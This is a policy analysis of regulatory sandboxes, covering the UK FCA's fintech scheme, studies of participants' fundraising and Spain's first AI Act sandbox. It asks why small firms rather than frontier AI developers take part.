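# Why startups rather than frontier AI developers enter regulatory sandboxes

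## How a regulatory sandbox works and what firms get from it

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which selected firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The firm gets access to the officials who interpret and enforce the rules and, in some schemes, temporary relief from particular rules. The regulator sees the product before it reaches a mass market. Sandboxes began in financial services. They have since appeared in transport, energy, telecommunications and health, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. More recently, they have appeared in artificial intelligence.

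Regulatory sandboxes have no universally accepted definition, as the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, acknowledges in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. It says a sandbox generally offers "temporary regulatory flexibility or waivers". The definition in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI products, doesn't include this. As Marcelin quotes it, a sandbox is a controlled framework in which an authority lets companies develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under an agreed plan. In practice, some programmes relax rules and others only explain them.

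### From drug trials to AI

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Sir Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical drug trials. The Treasury then asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, whether something similar could work in finance. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences.

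The FCA argued for the sandbox largely on the grounds that uncertainty about how the regulator will treat a product delays its launch and lowers what investors will pay for a stake in the firm. It cited estimates that such uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut a company's valuation by about 15%. Both figures came from work on medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they illustrate the problem but are less useful for measuring its size in finance.

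The FCA's scheme opened in 2016. Ellis's *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* reports that 69 firms applied for the first round and the FCA accepted 24. The FCA at first admitted firms in groups, or cohorts, with one group per round. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*, firms have been able to apply at any time of year since August 2021.

Other financial regulators copied the scheme quickly. In 2024 Ahern knew of financial sandboxes in 19 EU member states (about 70%). AI programmes followed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI. The AI Act then required every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one. The original deadline was August 2026, but the Commission's detailed rules of 10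 November 2026, whose preamble appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), give 2 August 2027.

### One firm's path through a sandbox

A start-up might have software that gives automated investment advice, a product the FCA used as an example in 2015, but no licence or in-house lawyers.

A firm starts by filling in an application form. In its application guide, the FCA asks about the firm's size, the partners it depends on, how the product works, its competitors and where the revenue will come from. The firm also submits a testing plan covering the hypothesis it wants to check, the timetable, the number and type of customers, what those customers could lose, and how the firm would wind the test down if it had to stop early. The firm hands over a good deal of sensitive material before getting anything back, though the FCA promises to keep the proposal confidential unless the law compels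 disclosure.

At this stage, the firm receives a decision. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first check takes two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then takes another eight to twelve. A firm that fails the first check gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal, whereas the Commission's rules for the EU's AI sandboxes provide for a right of appeal.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* list five tests. Four concern the product, which must be meant for the UK market, new, beneficial to consumers and ready to try on real customers. The fifth, need for support, has the most bearing on who gets in. An applicant's case is stronger if it has no other means of engaging with the FCA, and weaker if it already has a dedicated FCA supervisor or "significant regulatory compliance resource" of its own. Start-ups pass this test easily, while big banks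 have both. Even so, the FCA invites firms of all sizes on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page, and the firms it accepted in the first round included HSBC and Lloyds.

Authorities that run AI Act sandboxes will apply different criteria. Under the Commission's rules, as reproduced by Europalov, they weigh the legal difficulty a project raises, how much regulators could learn from it, and its public benefit, novelty and maturity.

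Once the FCA has accepted the start-up, a case officer works with it for about four weeks to settle the details of the test. The EU calls this agreement the sandbox plan. The Commission's draft rules required the plan to set out objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. In the FCA's illustration, the software advises a limited number of customers and, as a safeguard, financial advisers check each recommendation before any transaction goes through. The start-up must also apply for restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test.

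The test normally lasts around six months. The firm serves real customers on a small scale while the sandbox team monitors it closely. The firm learns whether people want the product and how the algorithm compares with a human adviser, and the regulator sees much of the same evidence.

When a test in the UK sandbox ends, the firm writes the final report within three months and, if the test has gone well, applies to have the restrictions on its licence lifted. In an AI Act sandbox, the authority writes the exit report, which describes what the firm did and the results, and provides written proof of the activities.

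Neither document is an approval or gives the product a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that it meets the law's requirements. That presumption would spare the provider from proving conformity another way. The bodies that later assess the product should take the exit report "positively" into account and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". Ahern observes that this report is the most a participant can tangibly take away. That seems a small reward for months of work, so most of the value must come from the conversations with the regulator along the way.

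### Guidance and waivers

Those conversations can produce guidance on how an existing rule applies to a firm's product. They can also produce a waiver, which is a regulator's decision not to apply a rule to a participant for a set time.

The FCA offers both, with several degrees of commitment:

| FCA tool | What the firm gets | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Informal steer | An early view of the regulatory implications | The firm relies on it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind |
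| Individual guidance | The FCA's reading of its rules for this particular test | It protects only a firm that acts in accordance with it |
| No-enforcement letter | A promise of no disciplinary action over the test | It ends with the test and leaves liability to customers intact |
| Waiver | Permission to depart from a particular FCA rule | It cannot touch national or international law |

Only the waiver helps a firm whose test would break a rule. The FCA can grant one only if complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. The FCA describes the sandbox as "not regulatory exempt".

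Firms also enter sandboxes for different reasons. When the FCA consulted the industry before launching its sandbox, it found that licensed firms worried mainly about how the regulator would react to something new, and about later enforcement. Unlicensed firms had to pay for a licence before they could find out whether anybody wanted their product. The sandbox therefore offers established companies reassurance and newcomers a cheaper way into the market.

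AI programmes offer different mixes of the two kinds of help. In Utah, a state office can grant up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, includes exemptions from state rules, capped fines and time to correct a breach. A company with a Utah waiver is still liable under Californian and federal law. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises participants on matters such as automated decisions and bias.

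The AI Act's sandboxes are closer to the French kind. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the work as examining new and complex legal questions that businesses bring. Ahern concludes that the Act's own requirements probably bind a participant during the test, though the Act could be clearer on this. Data protection and consumer law certainly continue to apply. A participant that acts in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act, but its obligations remain. The Act also makes an exception for the use of personal data in certain public-interest systems, but the exception is narrow and may be burdensome to use.

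Ahern offers a reason for the difference from finance. Financial sandboxes helped firms whose products did not fit older rules, whereas the AI Act is new and was written for AI, so the difficulty is working out what it requires. This is a fair argument, but it implies that participants have less to gain.

The EU's general policy on sandboxes is looser. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on common principles under which temporary exemptions can apply (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The text is a recommendation, which Divissenko (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026) describes as non-binding, so it does not change the AI Act.

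### Models, systems and frontier developers

The AI Act's sandboxes are for testing AI systems, which are products or services that use one or more models. A general-purpose AI model is a component of such systems that can perform many different tasks and be used in many products.

Suppose a start-up sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It pays a large AI company for access to a language model instead of training its own. The start-up writes the model's instructions, connects it to the employer's records, decides how a score becomes a place on the shortlist, and designs the screen where a recruiter can overrule the result. The model and these additions together make up the system. Tools that filter job applicants count as high-risk under the Act, as Ahern notes, so the start-up must demonstrate accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, among other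 things, before it can sell the product. The start-up is therefore the one with a reason to apply to a sandbox, and if it gets in, it is the participant and the company that trained the model is only a supplier.

France Travail, the French public employment service, took a tool for jobseekers that runs on a large language model into the CNIL's sandbox. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the resulting recommendations were standard prompts that direct users to enter as little personal data as possible and filters that block terms related to sensitive data. Both are changes to the system around the model and require nothing from the company that trained it.

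A model developer that sells a chat assistant under its own name is also the provider of an AI system, and could apply to a sandbox with that assistant. The test would then cover the assistant as a product, which is much less than everything the company does with its models.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX's AI division also train large models, and several Chinese companies publish models that trail the leaders by some months, so the boundary of the category is a matter of judgement.

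The EU already supervises frontier AI developers outside sandboxes, whether or not they apply to join one. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models and some systems that use them. Incidents at AI labs led to the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules in autumn 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

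### Who comes forward

Participation in a sandbox is voluntary under both the AI Act and the FCA's scheme, and a company that stays out can follow the ordinary route to market. For a high-risk AI system, that means applying technical standards and going through a conformity assessment. Ahern thinks many companies may prefer this route because they worry about confidentiality and would get neither waivers nor a presumption of conformity from an AI Act sandbox. The OECD also warns that participation is "not automatic". It advises authorities to offer incentives and encourage a mix of small and large firms, because otherwise the lessons will not be representative.

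The OECD worries about self-selection, the bias that arises when firms choose whether to be observed. For the recruitment start-up, several months of a regulator's attention may be worth far more than the effort of the paperwork. A company with a large legal department and regular contact with officials has less reason to apply, and would also find it harder to get in under criteria like the FCA's. Both effects increase the share of small firms in sandboxes, whatever the risks of their products. It is unclear whether the companies that train the most capable models ever have enough reason to apply.

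## Who enters financial sandboxes and what they gain

Finance has the longest record of which companies apply to regulatory sandboxes and what happens to those companies, and the best data is British. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up the first sandbox, which by 2022 had admitted more companies than any other, as Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan note in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022).

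### Who applied and who got in

In the first two cohorts, 146 firms applied to the FCA's sandbox, according to the *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The FCA accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. Some of the other nine could not secure a partner they needed. Deloitte, a consultancy that surveyed participants, counted 276 applications and 89 acceptances in total by the fourth cohort. By the fifth, the totals were 375 and 118, according to Goo and Heo's *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (2020). The FCA therefore accepted about one applicant in three throughout.

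The FCA reported that start-ups and firms without a licence were the keenest users of its sandbox in the first year. Later studies give a better idea of the participants' age and size. In the main sample of *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the median firm was four years old in 2019, and about three quarters were under six. The participants that Hellmann and colleagues studied had 22 employees on average. But Cornelli and colleagues excluded large and listed companies, and Hellmann and colleagues excluded firms more than seven years old at entry, so their figures describe the start-ups in the sandbox and are less useful for judging what share of all participants were small.

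The FCA also publishes a list of the firms it has accepted, with a short description of each product but not the firm's size or age. The list has about 150 entries for the seven cohorts that ran before 2021. Most are firms that few people outside the industry would know, such as FloodFlash, which sells insurance that pays out when a sensor detects water above a certain depth. By a rough count, one entry in seven belongs to a bank, another large company or an established institution such as the Post Office. Several start-ups appear twice. The FCA has accepted firms more slowly since it stopped admitting them in cohorts, and it lists about three dozen for the five years from 2021.

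### New to the FCA, but not necessarily small

In November, the FCA (2026) published a snapshot of applications to its sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, a service that helps firms understand how the rules apply to a new product. AI was the most common technology, featuring in 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025. Of the firms that used the services, 92% were doing so for the first time.

The 92% share of first-time applicants mainly means that few firms return. It doesn't measure firm size, since it includes a bank with 50,000 employees that applies for the first time and excludes a three-person company that comes back with a second product.

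According to the snapshot, about 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old, which is a better clue to size. Age is only a rough guide, since a large group can set up a new subsidiary to launch a product, but very few two-year-old companies are large.

The AI figure is weak evidence of whether companies that train AI models would want to enter a sandbox. The FCA describes firms that want to use AI to help people manage their money or help businesses process payments, and that are working out how to oversee that use. These are mostly financial companies with an AI component in their product.

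### What participants get out of it

In the FCA's 2017 report, firms said that help from their case officers got them to market sooner and saved them money on outside consultants. The tool the FCA used most was restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test, and nearly all the start-ups needed one. A licence also matters to them commercially, because investors can be reluctant to work with an unlicensed fintech (a company that applies new technology to finance).

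Firms also learned whether customers wanted their products. One participant guaranteed that it would sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's market value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans. Demand was higher than expected, and the firm used customers' reactions to set its price. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model significantly before launch.

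The larger participants reported a different kind of benefit, mostly quicker internal approval and better procedures for working with start-ups.

A start-up that passed the FCA's selection could still need a large company's cooperation, because the sandbox could not remove obstacles unrelated to the FCA. Banks refused to open accounts for some participants, particularly those working with digital currencies, and a few could not run their tests as planned. Small firms struggled to find customers to test on. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often failed to meet the conditions for an insurer's licence even inside the sandbox, and their alternative was to act as intermediaries for an established insurer.

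Three quarters of the 24 firms in the FCA sandbox's first cohort, or 18 firms, completed their tests. Of those, about 90% were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40%, or seven or eight firms, had received investment during or after the test. These numbers are small, and they come from the FCA, which runs the scheme and had no comparison group to show what would have happened to the same firms outside it.

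About 71% of past participants in the FCA's sandbox were still active in September 2026, according to the regulator's preliminary research. That may be a high rate for a group made up largely of start-ups, but it is hard to tell without a survival rate for similar firms. A company can also stay active after dropping the product it tested, and the FCA is still checking how many of the original products are in use.

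### Do participants raise more money?

Goo and Heo repeat a claim that firms' average investment rose 6.6 times after they left the UK sandbox. *Lessons from Financial Regulatory Sandbox on Financial Services Industry* reports that 36 fintech start-ups selected for South Korea's sandbox raised, on average, more than twice as much after selection as before. Each figure is weak evidence on its own that sandboxes help firms raise money, because start-ups that survive usually raise larger sums as they grow, whether or not they have been in a sandbox.

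Cornelli and colleagues, most of them economists at the Bank for International Settlements, tried to isolate the effect of sandbox entry on fundraising. PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, covered 106 of the 118 firms in the FCA's first five cohorts. The researchers excluded firms with missing data and eight that were large or belonged to listed groups, such as HSBC and Lloyds. They tracked the remaining 56 firms' fundraising quarterly from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019.

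They compared these firms with two groups. The first consisted of firms that entered the sandbox in a later cohort. Since the FCA eventually accepted all of these too, differences between accepted and rejected firms cannot explain the result. For the second group, they took a random sample of about 1,400 fintechs and selected 158 that had never entered but resembled the participants in age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive. They found matches for 54 of the 56 participants.

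Their method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a participant's fundraising after entry and subtracts the change over the same period among firms that were not in the sandbox. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × entered + firm effect + quarter effect + error

"Entered" is 0 until a firm joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as industry, and the quarter effect for anything that affects all firms at once, such as a boom in venture capital. The coefficient β measures the remaining change associated with entry.

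The estimate was about 0.15 in both comparisons, which Cornelli and colleagues interpret as a 15% increase in capital raised, worth about $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points from a base of 6.1%, an increase of roughly half. The gain peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years.

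The 15% figure mixes the chance of a deal with its size, so it doesn't mean that a typical funding round became 15% larger. In most quarters a firm raises nothing, and because zero has no logarithm, the formula adds 1 to every amount. The change in the probability of a deal is easier to interpret. If it lasted two years, it would amount to about one extra funding round for every four participants. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect of entry when they used statistical models designed for data with many zeros.

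Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) add in the later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, published in the *Review of Finance*, that entering the sandbox had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting. One would expect better survival if firms had more money. The increase in patenting is harder to credit to the sandbox, because the FCA chooses firms partly for the novelty of their products.

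The benefit was greatest for young firms and largely disappeared for those at least five years old. When Cornelli and colleagues put the large companies back into the sample, they found that small firms raised more after entry and large ones did not. If anything, the large ones raised less, but that was because two of them had raised a lot beforehand. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance also gained less. A company that has plenty of money and understands the rules therefore has little to gain in fundraising from a sandbox.

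### Why investors might care

An investor considering a young fintech has to judge whether the regulator will allow the product and whether the company is any good. A sandbox could help with either question.

One explanation for the extra money is that the sandbox reduces uncertainty about the rules. A firm that has worked with a case officer for six months spends less on finding out whether its product is legal, and is less likely to discover after launch that it isn't.

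The other explanation is that admission makes a company more credible. The FCA rejects two-thirds of applicants and looks for products that are new and good for consumers, so investors who cannot easily judge a company may take its acceptance as a sign of quality. Participants told Deloitte, in interviews quoted by Hellmann and colleagues, that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. The FCA insists, however, that it does not "pick winners".

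Cornelli and colleagues think sandbox entry helps firms raise money both because the regulator's vetting reassures investors and because it lowers regulatory costs. Their evidence for the reassurance is fairly good. After entry, firms attracted about 30% more new investors per deal, and a larger share came from the United States. New and American investors would know least about a small British company. The effect was also about twice as large for venture capital, where investors have little other information, as for other kinds of deal.

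The timing also suggests that investors were reacting to a firm's admission to the sandbox. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and when the researchers left out the first four quarters, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Since a test lasts around six months, much of the response came before investors could have seen the full results.

The evidence that clearer rules also helped is more indirect. It is mainly that firms led by someone with a legal or financial background gained less, presumably because they had less need of a case officer. But a chief executive who has worked in finance probably also knows more investors, and so would have less need of the regulator's approval to attract them.

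Cornelli and colleagues reject the simpler possibility that the sandbox is just good publicity, arguing that publicity should help every kind of firm equally. Their argument is not very convincing, since an unknown company has more to gain from being noticed, and they concede in a footnote that publicity could favour small and young firms.

The distinction matters because guidance would still be useful if the FCA let every firm in. A stamp of approval is valuable only if the regulator turns some firms away and investors don't already know the company, so a well-known bank like HSBC has no use for one.

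### A study that found no gain

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favorable conclusion. They paired each young participant with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, producing 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 with fundraising data. They could then test whether participants differed from similar companies and whether they did better after entering than before.

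Participants had about 22 employees on average, against 11 for the comparison firms, and were nearly five percentage points more likely to raise money in any given quarter. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entering the sandbox and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Their assets and staff numbers did not rise significantly after entry. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox is better at picking out promising companies than at improving them.

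Hellmann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with participants only, comparing earlier entrants with later ones much as Cornelli and colleagues did, and again found no gain. They attribute the disagreement at least partly to how the two teams adjust for characteristics such as a company's age. Cornelli and colleagues also compare each firm with its own past, while the main analysis by Hellmann and colleagues adjusts for industry, age and a London headquarters but not for other lasting differences between firms. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 38 pairs. Its margin of error includes an increase of three percentage points, the size that Cornelli and colleagues found, but not an increase of 50% on this sample's higher starting rate.

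Taken together, the two studies suggest that sandboxes probably give the youngest firms a modest, temporary boost. The exact figure of 15% is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

Hellmann and colleagues found signs of a benefit to other companies. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry within two or three quarters, and more of them raised money a year later. They suggest this is because competitors can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. Another possible explanation is that sandbox applicants tend to come from industries that are about to grow anyway. If competitors do copy accepted solutions, a firm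 can get some of the benefit of a sandbox by letting another firm enter first.

### Other countries and the cost

Goo and Heo studied whether a whole country attracts more fintech investment once it has a sandbox. They measured the total invested in fintech ventures, the average investment and the number of investments before and after sandboxes opened in nine early adopters: the UK, Singapore, Hong Kong, Australia, India, Canada, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Japan. They then compared these with countries that had no sandbox, drawn from the top 40 in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index, and ran a regression to separate the sandbox's effect from other influences. They conclude that sandboxes had a strongly positive effect on investment.

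This is weaker evidence than the studies of individual firms because it covers only nine countries, and a government that opens a sandbox is usually trying to help fintech in other ways at the same time.

Participants' own gains also seem too small to have moved the national investment figures much. If all 118 firms in the first five UK cohorts had each raised an extra $700,000, the total would be a little over $80 million. Venture capital investment in the UK was about £3.8 billion in 2016 alone, according to Cornelli and colleagues. Either sandboxes help many firms that never enter them, or something else was raising investment.

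The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covers 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, 70% of them in emerging and developing economies. It found that some firms had reached the market sooner, but that some sandboxes had prolonged the uncertainty they were supposed to reduce. Regulators reported mixed results on competition. A sandbox can make it easier for small firms to enter a market, but it can also put the firms it turns away at a disadvantage, which is hard to avoid if admission is treated as a sign of approval.

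The World Bank calls sandboxes "highly resource intensive". The CGAP-World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which had responses from 31 of the 62 financial regulators it approached, suggested that running one may cost more than $1 million. At that price, a sandbox with five firms would cost at least $200,000 per firm. Some countries opened sandboxes when they had hardly any fintech companies. Few firms applied and even fewer were admitted, and the World Bank thinks the cost to regulators there may have exceeded the benefit.

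The World Bank's point concerned markets with too few potential applicants, though people sometimes generalise it into a claim that sandboxes help few firms at high cost. Even in the UK, which had no such shortage, five cohorts produced only 118 participants in about two and a half years. Because a regulator has to do a lot of work for each firm, a sandbox is unlikely ever to cover more than a small part of a market.

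### Why most participants are small

Sandboxes may admit mostly small firms because the regulator prefers them or because most new financial companies are small, so the intake alone does not show that small firms want to join and large ones do not.

The possibility that start-ups dominate the sandbox because there are more of them gets too little attention. If the FCA had picked firms at random, most would still have been start-ups. Cornelli and colleagues could draw a random sample of about 1,400 fintechs, whereas Britain has only a handful of big high-street banks, and most of those appear on the FCA's list at least once. A larger share of big banks than of start-ups may well have entered.

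Small firms submit most applications, and the 2026 snapshot shows that applicants tend to be young firms even before the FCA selects among them. But a count of applications cannot show whether a small firm with a new product is more likely to apply than a large firm with one, because it doesn't include how many new products each kind of firm launches.

The effect of selection is the hardest to judge. The FCA encouraged firms of all sizes to apply for the fourth cohort, but its need-for-support test tends to count against large ones. Some large firms may read the criteria and decide not to apply, which would look like a lack of interest even though the criteria had deterred them.

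Hellmann and colleagues found a difference in staff numbers which suggests that selection, if anything, favours larger start-ups. This makes sense because a firm has to be ready to test and fit to hold a licence, but larger start-ups may also have been more likely to apply.

Acceptance rates by firm size would show whether large applicants fare worse, though not how many were put off applying. Comparing firms that were narrowly accepted with firms that were narrowly rejected would help separate the value of the regulator's approval from the quality of the company. The outside comparison firms in both UK studies never entered the sandbox, but some may have applied and been rejected. Only the FCA has the applications that would distinguish these from firms that never applied.

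## Who has entered AI sandboxes so far

Unlike the UK's financial regulator, Spain published the applications it rejected for its AI sandbox, along with most of the scores and a reason for each rejection. Spain is therefore the best place to find out whether small firms dominate because they apply more or because regulators prefer them. It was also the only EU member state with an operating AI sandbox in August 2025, according to a count by Ahern that Marcelin cites.

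Many more programmes exist outside the EU. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) found 23 countries planning or running a sandbox specifically for AI. But a count of programmes gives little information about participants, since a sandbox can have a dozen or none.

### How Spain chose its participants

Spain's digital ministry received 44 applications for 12 places in its AI sandbox between late December 2024 and 30 January 2025. The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025) explains the entry rules to potential applicants. The sandbox was limited to high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as biometrics, hiring, education, policing and border control, or covered by EU law on machinery and medical products. Systems had to be on the market or reasonably close to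 it. Applicants had to own the system's intellectual property and be based in Spain or, if based elsewhere in the EU, have a link to a Spanish company.

The ministry scored applications out of 100. It gave up to 30 points for social, business or public benefit and up to 20 for innovation or technical complexity. An application needed at least half the points in each of these two categories and at least half overall. The quality of the technical report was worth 10 points, and explainability, maturity and alignment with Spain's charter of digital rights were worth 5 each.

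The remaining 25 points depended on the types of organisation applying, such as SMEs (companies with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover), start-ups, users and collaborators. The make-up of the team could therefore earn more points than the novelty of the product. Every application also had to include between one and five SMEs or start-ups, so a company the size of Airbus could apply only with a smaller firm.

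The ministry then took the two best applications in each sector and added one system for in vitro diagnostics, which analyses samples such as blood, to widen the range. The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) gives the final scores:

| Participant | What it tested | Sector | Score |
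|---|---|---|---|
| Imotion Analytics | Monitoring of vehicles, crowds and transport sites | Critical infrastructure | 81.50 |
| Veridas | Age checks at vending machines | Biometrics | 78.85 |
| Adevinta Jobs | Ranking of applicants on the InfoJobs website | Employment | 77.08 |
| Dedomena | Credit scoring from bank transactions | Essential services | 77.00 |
| Herta Security | Facial recognition in crowds | Biometrics | 72.13 |
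| Loradix | Cybersecurity for electricity distribution | Critical infrastructure | 71.08 |
| Tucuvi | Automated phone calls to monitor patients | Medical products | 69.60 |
| Bit&Brain | Treatment and prevention of sleep problems | Medical products | 68.20 |
| A Galician IT research foundation | Processing of transcribed emergency calls | Essential services | 65.45 |
| Airbus Operations | Assistant for factory operating instructions | Machinery | 63.33 |
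| Made of Genes | Assessing the risk of metabolic disease | Medical products | 60.45 |
| Shakers | Matching freelancers with projects | Employment | 53.98 |

The limit of two participants per sector excluded six applicants that had scored higher than Shakers, which was admitted. One of the six, the Galician health service, scored 67.5 points, which was also more than three other participants scored. Airbus was the only machinery applicant whose system the ministry accepted as high-risk, so it needed only a passing score. Nobody qualified in education, justice or migration.

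### Large companies applied rarely but did well

The 44 applications came from 41 organisations, three of which applied twice. The ministry's lists don't give the organisations' sizes, so any classification is rough. Three organisations clearly belong to large companies: Airbus Operations, Banco de Sabadell, and Adevinta Jobs, part of an international classified-advertising group. Another eight are public bodies, foundations, associations or research centres. The other 30 or so are companies, most of them little known and probably small.

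Two of the three large companies got in, compared with nine of the 30 other companies and one of the eight public or non-profit bodies. Sabadell, which had a model for predicting financial vulnerability, came third in its sector. There is no sign that selection kept large companies out, though three applicants are far too few to show that Spain favoured them, and Airbus had no serious competition. Large companies made up 7% of applicants and 17% of those admitted, which is close to the one in seven on the British financial regulator's list.

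So small firms dominated in Spain mostly because of who applied. The call's published terms may still have deterred large companies, since they awarded points to SMEs and start-ups. The AI Act also gives small firms priority access, which could similarly affect who applies.

One official figure makes the applicants look smaller than they were. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) refers to "44 applications from 18 SMEs, 6 startups", which can't be right because the applicants included Airbus, a bank and a regional health service. The numbers seem to come from an earlier announcement, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), which reported that up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups were expected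 at the first meeting of the selected projects. That would average two small firms per project, which fits the rule that each application had to include at least one.

### What participants did, and what they hoped to get

The sandbox began in April 2025 with training on the AI Act's requirements. The organisers then compared each system with those requirements and agreed a plan with the provider to close the gaps. After making the changes, the provider assessed its own system and went through a simulation of the conformity assessment that high-risk systems must pass before sale. The tests covered documentation, human oversight, error rates, robustness and demographic bias, according to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

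All 12 participants therefore brought much the same legal question, how to meet the high-risk requirements, but the regulators with an interest in the answer varied by participant. The data protection agency, the central bank and the aviation safety agency all took part, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). A firm like Dedomena, whose credit scoring involves both personal data and lending, might otherwise have had to approach several of these regulators separately.

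Eleven of the 12 systems had completed the programme by the closing event in June 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The completion rate was higher than in the first British financial cohort, but the two aren't really comparable because the Spanish participants mainly had to adapt and document an existing product.

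The main public result was a set of 16 guides, published in December 2025 while the sandbox was still running. Two introduce the AI Act, 13 deal with technical subjects such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity, and the last is a set of checklists. They are not binding, and AESIA plans to revise them as EU standards and guidelines develop. Any company can use them, including one that never applied to the sandbox. This helps the market as a whole but weakens the case for taking part, since a company with its own compliance department can read the guides instead of attending the year of meetings.

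Participants had other reasons to join. Veridas' *AI Sandbox in Spain* lists official recognition first among the benefits, followed by a role in shaping European standards, access to training and experts, and validation of the company's product. The emphasis on recognition is unsurprising because Veridas published this as marketing, but it does match the evidence on young firms in finance.

Veridas sells biometric identification and authentication, which it says are low or minimal risk under the AI Act. Veridas explains that it entered the sandbox with age checks for vending machines that sell tobacco because the sandbox took only high-risk systems. Companies therefore select which product the regulator sees, as well as whether to enter at all. A regulator could have a company in its sandbox for a year and learn little about the company's main business.

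Entry was free, but Spain didn't pay participants for their time. Shakers first applied while the AI Act was still a draft. Its chief executive, Nico de Luis, told the start-up news site Sifted at the time that with some financial support the company could have hired another person to handle the paperwork and communication with the government. One extra employee is a serious expense for a small recruitment company but not for Airbus or Google. The staff time required should therefore discourage small firms more than large ones, so it can't explain why so few large companies applied.

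In *Supporting Small and Medium Enterprises in AI Development*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, Kaakkurivaara (2025) analysed two questionnaires, from autumn 2024 and spring 2025, on SMEs' attitudes to AI, its regulation and the planned sandboxes. The questions included how much respondents valued the chance to test their systems in a sandbox and whether they planned to use one to assess compliance. Kaakkurivaara concludes that sandboxes can help SMEs understand the rules, give them a safe place to test, and improve communication with regulators.

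This is evidence about expectations, because hardly any respondents can have been in an AI Act sandbox. Only Spain's was open, and it had just started. Respondents may also approve of a free service in a questionnaire without being willing to commit staff to it for a year. Because the study is about SMEs, it can't show whether they want sandboxes more than large companies do.

### No frontier developer applied in Spain

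OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral are not among the lead applicants in the full list of 44 applications, admitted and rejected, that the Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (2025) published in March 2025. The list doesn't name the users and collaborators that applicants could bring with them, so one of the seven could have taken part as a partner. The ministry expected these partners to include one French company.

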